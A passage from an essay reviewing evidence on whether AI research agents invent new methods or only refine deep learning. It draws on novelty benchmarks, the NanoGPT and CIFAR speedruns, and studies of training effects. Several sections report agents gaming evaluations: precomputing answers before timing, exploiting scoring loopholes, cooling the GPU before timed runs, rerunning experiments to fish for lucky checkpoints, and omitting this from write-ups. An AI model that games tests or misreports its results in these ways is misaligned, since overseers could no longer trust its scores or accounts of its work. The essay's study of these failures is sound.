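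The rules of the search favored such changes. ASI-Arch stopped any run more than twice as slow as the baseline. It also threw out every design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. That assumption is usually sensible, but under this rule ASI-Arch would also have discarded a real breakthrough of that size.

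### Would a better searcher find something else?

People had settled most of the outcome of these searches before they began, so this record does not show that automation produces refinements by its nature. Zoph and Le's controller could choose among roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, all of them recurrent. Within a year, people at the same company had dropped recurrence and invented the transformer. No improvement in the controller would have let it find the transformer, which was outside its search space, so its failure to do so is not evidence about how inventive a machine can be.

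The systems doing the searching were also poor at research. Evolutionary search changes programs at random, without any understanding of why the last change worked. The language models in ASI-Arch's main search were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are far behind the models of late 2026. A stronger agent could tell without running a program that it will fail, and could write programs that can't be built from a predefined list of operations. Bender and colleagues' results suggest that such skill would matter most in large search spaces, where random search falls furthest behind.

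As search spaces grew wider, working designs became rarer, so researchers started their searches from designs that already worked. The Evolved Transformer and Primer started from the transformer, Lion from AdamW, and ASI-Arch from DeltaNet. This pattern is harder to blame on narrow spaces or weak search methods, since a more capable agent will face the same choice. It can start from a good design and expect a modest gain soon, or start from nothing and expect most attempts to fail. Companies that pay for the compute will usually prefer the first option, unless the agent can give them a good reason to expect more from the second.

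The way candidates were evaluated also favored refining deep learning. Except in AutoML-Zero, these searches trained every candidate network by gradient descent before scoring it, so a design that needed another way of learning could not have done well. An agent free to change the training method as well as the network would avoid this obstacle, but it would still face the problem of low early scores.

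The record is therefore good evidence about research in which people choose the search space and the metric, and a machine looks for the best candidate. Research agents that work this way will probably keep refining deep learning, however capable they become. The record is much weaker evidence about agents that choose their own questions, and the originality of their proposals matters more.

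## How original the methods of current AI research agents are

Language-model agents can write almost any program, which gives them more freedom than most of the earlier searches had. The methods they write are therefore better evidence of how original they are. Their scores alone are poor evidence, because an agent can score well by carefully tuning a familiar method. Several research groups have compared the agents' methods with earlier human work.

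### Counting the parts that differ

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 327 human methods for six standard tasks, such as recognizing bird species and forecasting weather measurements. Language models described each method from its code and grouped steps that do the same job into modules. Each module's options are the alternatives that people had used for it, and human experts corrected the result. Each method is then a list of choices, one per module. The list leaves out settings such as the learning rate.

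The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For an agent's method a and the set H of human methods, what matters is the nearest human method:

d(a, H) = the smallest number of differing modules between a and any method in H

Suppose that a task has four modules and that people have published two methods for it:

| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
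|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Cropped picture | Whole picture | Whole picture |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer | Transformer |
| Error measure | Standard | Specialized | Standard |
| Prediction | One network | One network | Average of five networks |

The agent's method differs from A in three modules and from B in two, so its distance is 2. Its error measure comes from A, and only the averaging is new. Yang and colleagues would add averaging to the possible values for the prediction module and still count the method as inside the human-derived space, because a method is outside only if the existing modules can't describe it.

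The study tested six agents on the six tasks, with and without a supply of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. Each configuration had 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten solutions. The agent matched or beat the best human result in 10 configurations, eight of them on a single task, classifying the emotions in short texts. Of all the agents' methods, 45.3% matched a human method in every module, another 28.4% differed from one in only a single module, and 96.8% fell within the human-derived space.

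That last figure makes the agents look less original than they were, because a method with a new value in an existing module counts as inside. A better measure is the share of the agents' individual choices that had already appeared in human methods, which was 95.3%. The agents also reused the same designs, with a median of only 3.5 different designs per configuration. Few of them were copying papers they had just read, since they opened 5.4% of the references supplied to them, and an agent searched for existing methods for its task in only two of the 60 configurations with internet access.

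Unusual designs mostly did badly. None of the 23 solutions outside the space reached the top quarter for its task. In weather forecasting, however, the best agent method differed from every human method in at least three modules and beat the human record.

However, a method's distance from human methods does not measure its importance. In a space with an optimizer module, replacing AdamW with Muon would move a method by one module, the same distance as replacing AdamW with an optimizer that everyone abandoned decades ago. An important invention could therefore be very close to a human method. The 4.7% of choices that people had not used are the ones to check for such an invention, though most of them are probably minor.

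### Novelty according to expert readers

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate invention from tuning. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as its optimizer or error measure. The agent sees the full code of at least three strong human methods but may edit only the part of the program containing that component. It can't train for longer or enlarge the network past a fixed limit, and its method has to work in at least three settings.

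Lyu and colleagues use a scale on which the worst human method for a measurement gets 0 and the best gets 50. Different human methods do best in different settings, so the best human method for each task averages only 42.6. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the five models they tested on every task, averaged 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after revising its work.

Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods available to them and presented the result as new. New mechanisms were rare and usually came with no explanation of why they should help. Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission's code resembled each human method. For the three weakest models, a submission's score correlated with the scores of the human methods it resembled, which suggests imitation.

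The tasks also encouraged this. The agents had access to finished human solutions and could test their own at most three times. Lyu and colleagues made the editable part just large enough to fit the established methods, which keeps the comparison clean but leaves little room for anything larger than a component change.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covered a broader set of 36 tasks, including developing models and making programs run faster. Seven models each made three attempts at every task, and each model's best attempt at each task was kept, giving 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' code changes and notes, then put each solution into one of eight categories. People reviewed every solution it labeled novel.

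Only three solutions, or 1.2%, kept the label. Another 111 combined several known techniques, and 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring. In a separate part of the study, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to speed up a standard calculation, but it had computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began.

Kimi K2.7 Code produced one of the three novel solutions. Its task was to predict the next picture in a sequence, and it did this by estimating how things were moving and shifting the previous picture to match. The techniques were familiar, but Li and colleagues counted Kimi's use of them as new. None of the three solutions introduced a new basic technique.

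The 1.2% figure may be too low, because reviewers could remove solutions from the novel category but didn't look for novel ones the model had placed in other categories. Many of the tasks also reward speed, and combining known techniques is a sensible way to make a program faster. Even so, when agents departed from the usual methods, they found a loophole about five times as often as they found a new approach.

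### Agents that looked more original than medalists

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) reached a quite different result. They used ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Participants had published between 877 and 3,747 programs for each competition. A search tool found the human programs most similar to an agent's solution, and GPT-5 rated how much the solution differed from them on a scale from 0 to 4.

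GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42, while programs by people who reached gold-medal level averaged 0.74. The weaker model Qwen3-32B scored 0.84, which was not reliably different from the gold medalists' score. A solution could also look new because it was unrelated to the task, so Bhushan and colleagues also rated programs written for a different competition. Those averaged 2.39, well above GPT-5's score, so GPT-5's solutions were unusual but still relevant.

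The approaches often weren't good, though. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs reached medal level. In a run on recognizing diseases in cassava leaves, GPT-5 found an approach with the highest possible novelty rating on its fourth attempt. It spent its remaining six attempts refining that approach and barely improved the result.

The comparison probably favors the agents. People submitted the medal-level programs after the competition had closed, when they could study everyone else's work, so some resemblance was likely. The evidence for the GPT-5 judge's reliability is also limited. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of human readers (0.73) in a test that compared an agent's attempts with its own earlier ones, not with human programs.

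Much of the conflict with Yang and colleagues probably comes from comparing agents' methods with different human work. If an agent uses a published technique in a Kaggle competition where nobody else had tried it, its method looks original compared with the other entries but not with the research literature. The literature is the better comparison for judging whether agents could discover a new paradigm.

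### Seventy-seven records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, has a public history of what people and agents contributed to the same problem. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR's grades for how non-obvious each idea was run from shallow through moderate and deep to breakthrough. METR also recorded where each idea came from:

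| Origin | Meaning | Speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | A faster library for computing attention |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | 3.0-fold | Shortcut connections borrowed from image networks |
| Invented | The core idea began in the speedrun | 1.6-fold | Muon |

These factors multiply to the total of 31, apart from rounding. Shallow and moderate ideas together contributed a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.5 for all deeper ideas. One contributor got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to newly released software.

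So most of the speedup came from borrowed techniques, even in a contest among people. But the speedup within the contest understates the value of invention, because Muon later helped train some very large models. Inventions also became more common. Muon was the only one among the first 20 records, which mostly applied techniques researchers elsewhere already knew, while a third of the later records were inventions.

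Four of the later records credit an AI agent together with a person. The agents improved how the GPUs shared their work, made two calculations more efficient, and changed the training schedule. METR graded all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If agents invented as often as the later contributors did, the chance of seeing no invention in four records would still be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. We also don't know how much the human partners directed the work, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used. One of the agents, Station, made a useful discovery without a new idea when it found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

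To get cleaner evidence, METR (2026) had six models continue from record 78, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, as much as one or two typical human contributions.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. Its best idea was to reorganize how text reaches the GPUs, which it found by examining how long each training step took. Human contributors more often change the network or the surrounding software in ways that also help other models.

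### Stronger models in 2026

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes about 10,000 training runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models worked on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to reach the target in as few steps as possible by changing only the optimizer, the starting weights and the training settings. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

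Opus got its result by building on human entries. One important ingredient, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, was in a public submission that Opus found only after Prime Intellect's staff restarted the agent. In separate runs, both agents could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline.

Those failures are hard to interpret, because the ideas may have been bad or the agents may have tested them badly. The agents didn't always adjust the learning rate to suit a new optimizer before trying it, and Prime Intellect thought this led them to drop promising ideas too soon.

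Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models with no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing about 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

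None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found the same successful ideas. The best models were better experimenters. They repeated tests whose results were unclear and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one test or because of a bug in their own code.

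Fable did something slightly more original in the CIFAR speedrun, where the aim is to train a network to 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs as quickly as possible on one GPU. It started from a record of 1.98 seconds and cut the time to 1.83. Because training steps take less time with smaller pictures, its main idea was to train first on pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on slightly larger ones, and at the full 32 by 32 only for the last part of training.

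People had long used this technique in similar ImageNet contests, but it had not appeared in the public CIFAR entries. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had considered the idea but never tried it. Opus wrongly thought a known solution already included it.

Much of Fable's apparent progress was cheating. The test program measured a 22% improvement, which fell to 7.6% after people removed tricks such as letting the GPU cool for a minute before the timed part. The remaining gain was real, and the idea behind it counts as imported or adapted on METR's scale.

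### What the fair baseline is

Most human research also recombines known parts, so a low rate of novelty among agents means little without a human rate to compare it with. Even among the later speedrun records, two thirds used imported or adapted methods, and the gold medalists averaged only 0.74 out of 4.

Yang and colleagues give no such comparison for their 327 human methods. A fair comparison would measure each human paper's distance only from methods published before it. If 45% of those papers matched an earlier method in every module, the agents' 45.3% would be unremarkable. The human figure is probably lower, since a method that matches an old one is hard to publish, but how much lower is unknown.

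That pressure to publish something new also makes the comparison unfair to agents. The human collections contain work that somebody judged worth publishing, whereas the agents' totals include every solution they submitted. The agents had a day or less for most of these tasks, and their instructions usually rewarded high scores rather than new ideas. A researcher with one day and the same instructions would probably pick a known method and tune it.

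In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came closer to a like-for-like test. They gave agents and 28 experienced researchers the same benchmarks for faults such as deception. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best methods scored higher than the researchers' on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one. But the agents could test and revise about 150 methods per fault, while the researchers couldn't test theirs at all. The result shows the value of many quick experiments, but it doesn't show that the agents started with better ideas.

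### Moving further or only scoring higher

Stronger models have clearly scored higher, but the evidence that they have also moved further from known methods is mixed. GPT-5's solutions were more unusual than Qwen3-32B's in the Kaggle study, and the weaker models in MLS-Bench showed clearer signs of imitation. But the three novel solutions that Li and colleagues confirmed came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0 rather than the two highest-scoring models, although three cases are too few to show a pattern.

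The software around a model also affects how original its methods are. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in two agents, Codex and MLEvolve. At least 68% of Codex's methods were within one module of a human method, compared with 16% of MLEvolve's, but MLEvolve ranked last overall among the six agents. A developer can therefore get stranger methods from the same model by changing how it searches, but being strange does not by itself make a method useful.

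In the speedrun, the gains came mostly from better experiments with familiar ideas. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that their agents' scores kept rising while the variety of the agents' ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Fable's CIFAR result is the best sign of growing originality in these tests, but it applied a known technique to a neighboring contest. All of these results are refinements, and nearly all are component changes.

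Better experimenting could still help with larger changes, because an agent that returns to rejected ideas is less likely to abandon a new design permanently after a low first score. But in these contests another test usually took minutes, while a rival to deep learning might need years of development.

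## Whether training on existing literature keeps AI researchers within it

Research agents may propose familiar methods because of their training. A language model learns most of what it knows about AI from published papers, code and discussions, and most of the recent work there takes deep learning for granted. If training confines a model to what it has read, stronger models will refine deep learning more skillfully but never leave it. Training could confine a model in several ways, some of which developers could fix more easily than others.

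### Predicting what usually comes next

Pre-training raises the probability a model gives to whatever came next in each training text, so the model learns to predict what usually follows in similar texts. If 95 out of 100 programs that train a neural network use AdamW, a model trained on them gives AdamW a probability of about 95% where a new program chooses its optimizer. The model can still write something rare, but only if the context makes it more likely or random sampling happens to select it.

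Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe cases of such habits overriding direct instructions. They built a chain of agents to take research from an idea to a finished paper, with Claude Code writing and running the experiments. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for a cloud service, although its instructions contained the current one. It was also told to search for the newest version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed the version it knew. After an error, it often blamed the libraries and went back to the versions it remembered.

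An agent can start with an unusual idea and end up testing an ordinary one. In another project, the plan was to combine a world model with a method that searches a tree of possible futures. The program hit a time limit after 1% of its training steps, and the agent rewrote it around actor-critic learning, a simpler and very common method.

Trehan and Chopra ran only four projects, using models that are now more than a year old, and most of their examples concern software habits. But this kind of drift would be worst for a new paradigm, which would have no finished libraries and would probably break often at first.

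### Training on people's preferences

After pre-training a model, developers usually train it to give answers that people prefer. If people tend to prefer the more familiar of two good answers, the model learns to give fewer unusual ones. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of training made answers considerably less varied than training on example answers did.

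Different companies' models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Shared training data may be part of the reason. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford point out that modern models are all closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text written by other models.

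A model that usually compares time to a river may not be as repetitive when it proposes research plans, and it may produce other comparisons if someone asks for 50 different ones. Developers can also avoid this repetition fairly easily, for example by having a model propose ideas before preference training.

### Rewarding ideas that work

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested what happens when a model learns from how well its own ideas perform. In their system, a language model proposes ideas in plain words. Other software turns each idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. One task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the other was to improve how a small model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning.

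Researchers trained the model Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. In the speedrun task, it proposed 128 ideas per round. Each idea earned a higher reward if the resulting network predicted text more accurately, and no reward if the code failed. Over 68 rounds the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

The ideas also became much less varied. The number that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 of the 128 in the first round to 119 by the end. One change was swapping one standard way of rescaling the network's internal values for another, and the other was averaging the weights over time.

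A made-up example shows why. Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and scores 50, while an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and scores 70, and failed runs score zero. Their average scores are 47.5 and 28, so the training favors the simple idea. But out of 128 ambitious attempts, about 51 would run and score 70, and a researcher looking for a breakthrough needs only one of those.

The model's reasoning also became shorter, probably because longer reasoning led to complicated ideas whose code often failed. Si and colleagues tried penalizing similar ideas, saw no clear gain in the first rounds, and stopped.

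This is strong evidence about one model and one training method on two tasks. The effect should weaken as models become better programmers. If the ambitious idea in the example ran 80% of the time, its average would be 56 and the training would favor it. But better programming would not solve the problem of low early scores.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Published papers mostly describe what worked. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on problems that Erdős had posed. Sawhney and Sellke found that the model suggested plausible strategies but was often too confident in existing methods. This didn't surprise them, because mathematical papers rarely explain why a more obvious strategy fails.

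In AI research, a model that has read mainly about successful neural networks may also underestimate how often they fail, and so see little reason to look for anything else. But some failed alternatives to deep learning go unpublished too, and a model that hasn't read about them might be more willing to try them again.

Sawhney and Sellke were describing their experience rather than an experiment. Agents could also help fill this gap, since they can easily record every failed attempt. The one project that Trehan and Chopra's agents completed was about a failure, showing that a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training can stop working on better-trained models.

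### Telling invention from recall

These mechanisms are reasons to expect unoriginal research, but they don't show that a model can't invent something. A direct test has to rule out recall, which can look like insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted Lorentz's. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials with the original names and 48% with the names disguised, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

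Recall may not explain the whole difference. The model also got 83% right on two constructed cases with names. It presumably hadn't read about these cases, so the names may have helped in some other way. But the result shows why researchers look for discoveries that are missing from a model's training data.

The research organization Epoch AI built a test of this kind, InnovationEval, around a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen SDPO, each had to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

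On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise the score of a method that did little, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both agents explained their supposed inventions in detail but barely acknowledged the work they had built on. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence that its work is original.

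Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several experiments produced poor results. Neither model matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

Making the idea work was therefore hard even for models that knew it, so the 15% reflects more than a lack of ideas. The figure also comes from a single target, SDPO, which is one success among many human projects. Another human team with the same budget might not have matched it either. Because SDPO is a refinement of training, the agents' failure shows a weakness in refinement as well as in going beyond it.

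### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so it could search the web without finding the answers. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables was built to handle. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

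| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores meant a clear rejection, but originality was not the worst problem. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses when it attempted one of the questions with different software.

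If reading the literature were the main obstacle, the opening proposals should have been the weak part of the agents' work. AI as Normal Technology reports that the study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an approach and could not use criticism. The second explanation would be a failure of research taste, which better training might correct without changing what the models read.

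Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both tests a quarter of the time. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

*ResearchGym* (2026) shows why the number of attempts matters. An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of five research tasks and beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 runs. In that run it also beat the human solution, which came from a paper that a leading conference had singled out. An agent with that success rate would fail in both of two attempts 87% of the time. For discovery, a rare success can matter more than a good average, provided someone can recognize it.

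### Models that stop before Einstein

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a much harder test, which is to train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The news report *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this "would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The model could build on special relativity and Einstein's first work on gravity, both of which he had published by 1911.

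Developers have to train such a model from scratch, because telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably remove what it learned from later text (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Hla told the model about experiments that had required new physics to explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it couldn't develop the idea, and in most cases it only imitated the language of old physics texts.

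Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 description of a computing machine. So far they have shown the more modest result that talkie, after seeing a few examples, can write very short programs in Python, a language created decades after its cutoff. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is a very small but real step beyond its training text.

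Talkie also learned about events after its cutoff, including Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or old books with modern introductions. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their historical texts extensively and built a test of 2,344 events to check whether their model had learned anything from after its cutoff. A model that produced general relativity would need even stricter checks, because a single modern footnote might contain the crucial idea.

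A failure is harder to interpret, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Historical models are also small, and errors in scanned text hold them back. In one comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than the research agents of 2026 and would probably fail whatever it had read.

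*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test, in which AI systems look for simple hidden laws in artificial worlds. Researchers can create as many worlds as they like, so they would not have to rely on one famous case. Zhang describes a somewhat similar experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave an orbit model several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned from them, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system. This shows that learning from data need not lead to the simple law behind it. The experiment is weaker evidence about research agents, which can write down a law and test it.

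Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind sees a more fundamental obstacle. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models can generalize from many examples and derive consequences from assumptions, but can't invent the assumptions. Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by generalizing, so Zahavy thinks he needed an intuitive jump from experience. Zahavy proposes giving AI a similar grounding through world models that obey physics.

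His example supports the claim that Einstein needed to do more than generalize from data, but it doesn't show that language models can only generalize. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came four months after Zahavy's paper, and Mullainathan regards the disproof as real conceptual progress. According to Zhang, Mullainathan thinks the model introduced small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas from existing mathematics.

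### People read the same papers

Human researchers also learn from the existing literature. People who had read about recurrent networks for years invented the transformer, so reading about one design doesn't prevent someone from inventing another.

Each person reads only a small part of the literature, and different people read different parts, while copies of one model share everything they have learned. Teams of different agents might restore some of that variety. People also hear about failed experiments from colleagues and know many things about the world that they didn't learn from reading. These differences could make a group of people more original than many copies of one model, but they don't set a fixed limit on what the model can propose.

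Factors other than the literature also draw research towards deep learning. AutoML-Zero was not trained on any papers and still rediscovered backpropagation. Removing today's papers from an agent's training might therefore change its ideas less than changing the problems it works on.

### Learning from their own experiments

Agents can also run experiments and learn things that no paper contains. Si and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary search that showed a model the results of earlier ideas without changing its weights. At first, half of the new proposals combined and varied ideas that had beaten the starting method, and the other half had to be completely different from earlier ideas. In the speedrun task, the search worked much better than asking the model for the same number of ideas without showing it any results.

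| | Accuracy in mathematics | Time to train the speedrun network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from students on a Stanford course. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by removing parts of the standard training method and then tuning the settings. Its experiments had shown that a well-known improvement didn't help in this case. That finding is useful, but it led back to a simpler, older method rather than to a new one.

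Some of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no tool for searching the literature. One idea was to mix information from the last two or three tokens into each position before computing attention. A recent paper had proposed a similar layer, so the model may have arrived at a current research idea independently. But Primer had described a related change in 2021, and the model could have adapted that. Si and colleagues didn't try to judge how new the ideas were.

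Experiments can take an agent beyond the existing literature, but it still needs a rule for deciding which results to build on. The search gradually reduced the share of completely different ideas and developed further only ideas that had beaten the starting method, much as in hill climbing.

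## Whether more ordinary research leads to a change of paradigm

Research agents have so far mostly done what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles within deep learning. Kuhn thought such work eventually exposes the faults of the framework it relies on. If he was right, agents that only refine deep learning could still hasten its replacement by doing decades of ordinary research in a few years.

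### How routine work produces a crisis

Researchers who share a framework can concentrate on details, so their predictions become more precise. Precise predictions are easier to prove wrong, so researchers begin to find anomalies, which are results that should not occur if the framework is right. Most anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations. If the best people in the field fail for long enough to explain an important one, confidence in the framework falls and researchers try ideas they would once have dismissed. Kuhn called this a crisis. It ends when a rival framework explains the anomaly and enough researchers adopt it.

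By the 19th century, astronomers using Newton's laws could predict the planets' positions so accurately that small errors stood out. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than predicted. He again suspected unseen matter, but nobody found it, and general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Nobody could have known in 1859 that Mercury's discrepancy, unlike that of Uranus, would require new physics.

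On this account, faster normal science brings revolutions sooner, because it finds anomalies earlier and rules out ordinary explanations more quickly. But Le Verrier needed observations of Mercury going back to 1697, which faster calculation could not have replaced. Mercury's orbit showed that something was wrong with Newton's theory, but not what should replace it. Einstein reached general relativity mainly by trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity.

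### Crowding in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that more research can make a field harder to change. They compare papers to grains of sand falling on a pile. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. Many new ideas arriving together may likewise prevent any one of them from being widely accepted. Overloaded readers also judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, which encourages authors to stay close to famous work.

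They tested this on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. When a subject had 1,000 new papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74, so the same papers largely stayed at the top.

They also used the disruption index, which compares three groups of later papers. N₁ is the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, N₂ the number that cite both, and N₃ the number that cite only the references:

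D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

If the three numbers are 30, 10 and 60, D is 0.2. A paper that makes its predecessors unnecessary scores close to 1, and one that people always cite together with its predecessors scores close to −1.

| Papers published in the field each year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a score above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
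| Implied number in the top 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

The last row multiplies the share by the number of papers. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. So more research produces more highly disruptive work in total, but with steeply falling returns.

Unusual work may also fail to spread. In a small field, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields it took less than a year, which suggests that ideas needing time to gather support rarely succeeded there. A rival to deep learning that scored poorly at first would need that time.

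Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they accounted for the passage of time, but they can't rule out other causes. A stable list of most-cited papers also doesn't prove that a field has stopped advancing. Molecular biology has had the same most-cited paper since 1982, and Chu and Evans don't consider that field stagnant.

### Disputes over the disruption index

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017, later published in *Nature*), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied the index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. People working alone produced highly cited papers as often as teams of five, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive. About two thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist. The pattern did not hold consistently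 in computing, where most results appear in conference papers, which their data left out.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) attribute larger teams' lower disruption scores to their longer reference lists. The longer the list, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it. The average score turns negative at about 11 references. When Huang and Xie instead compared each paper with one reference at a time and averaged the results, disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Their measure also ranked a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

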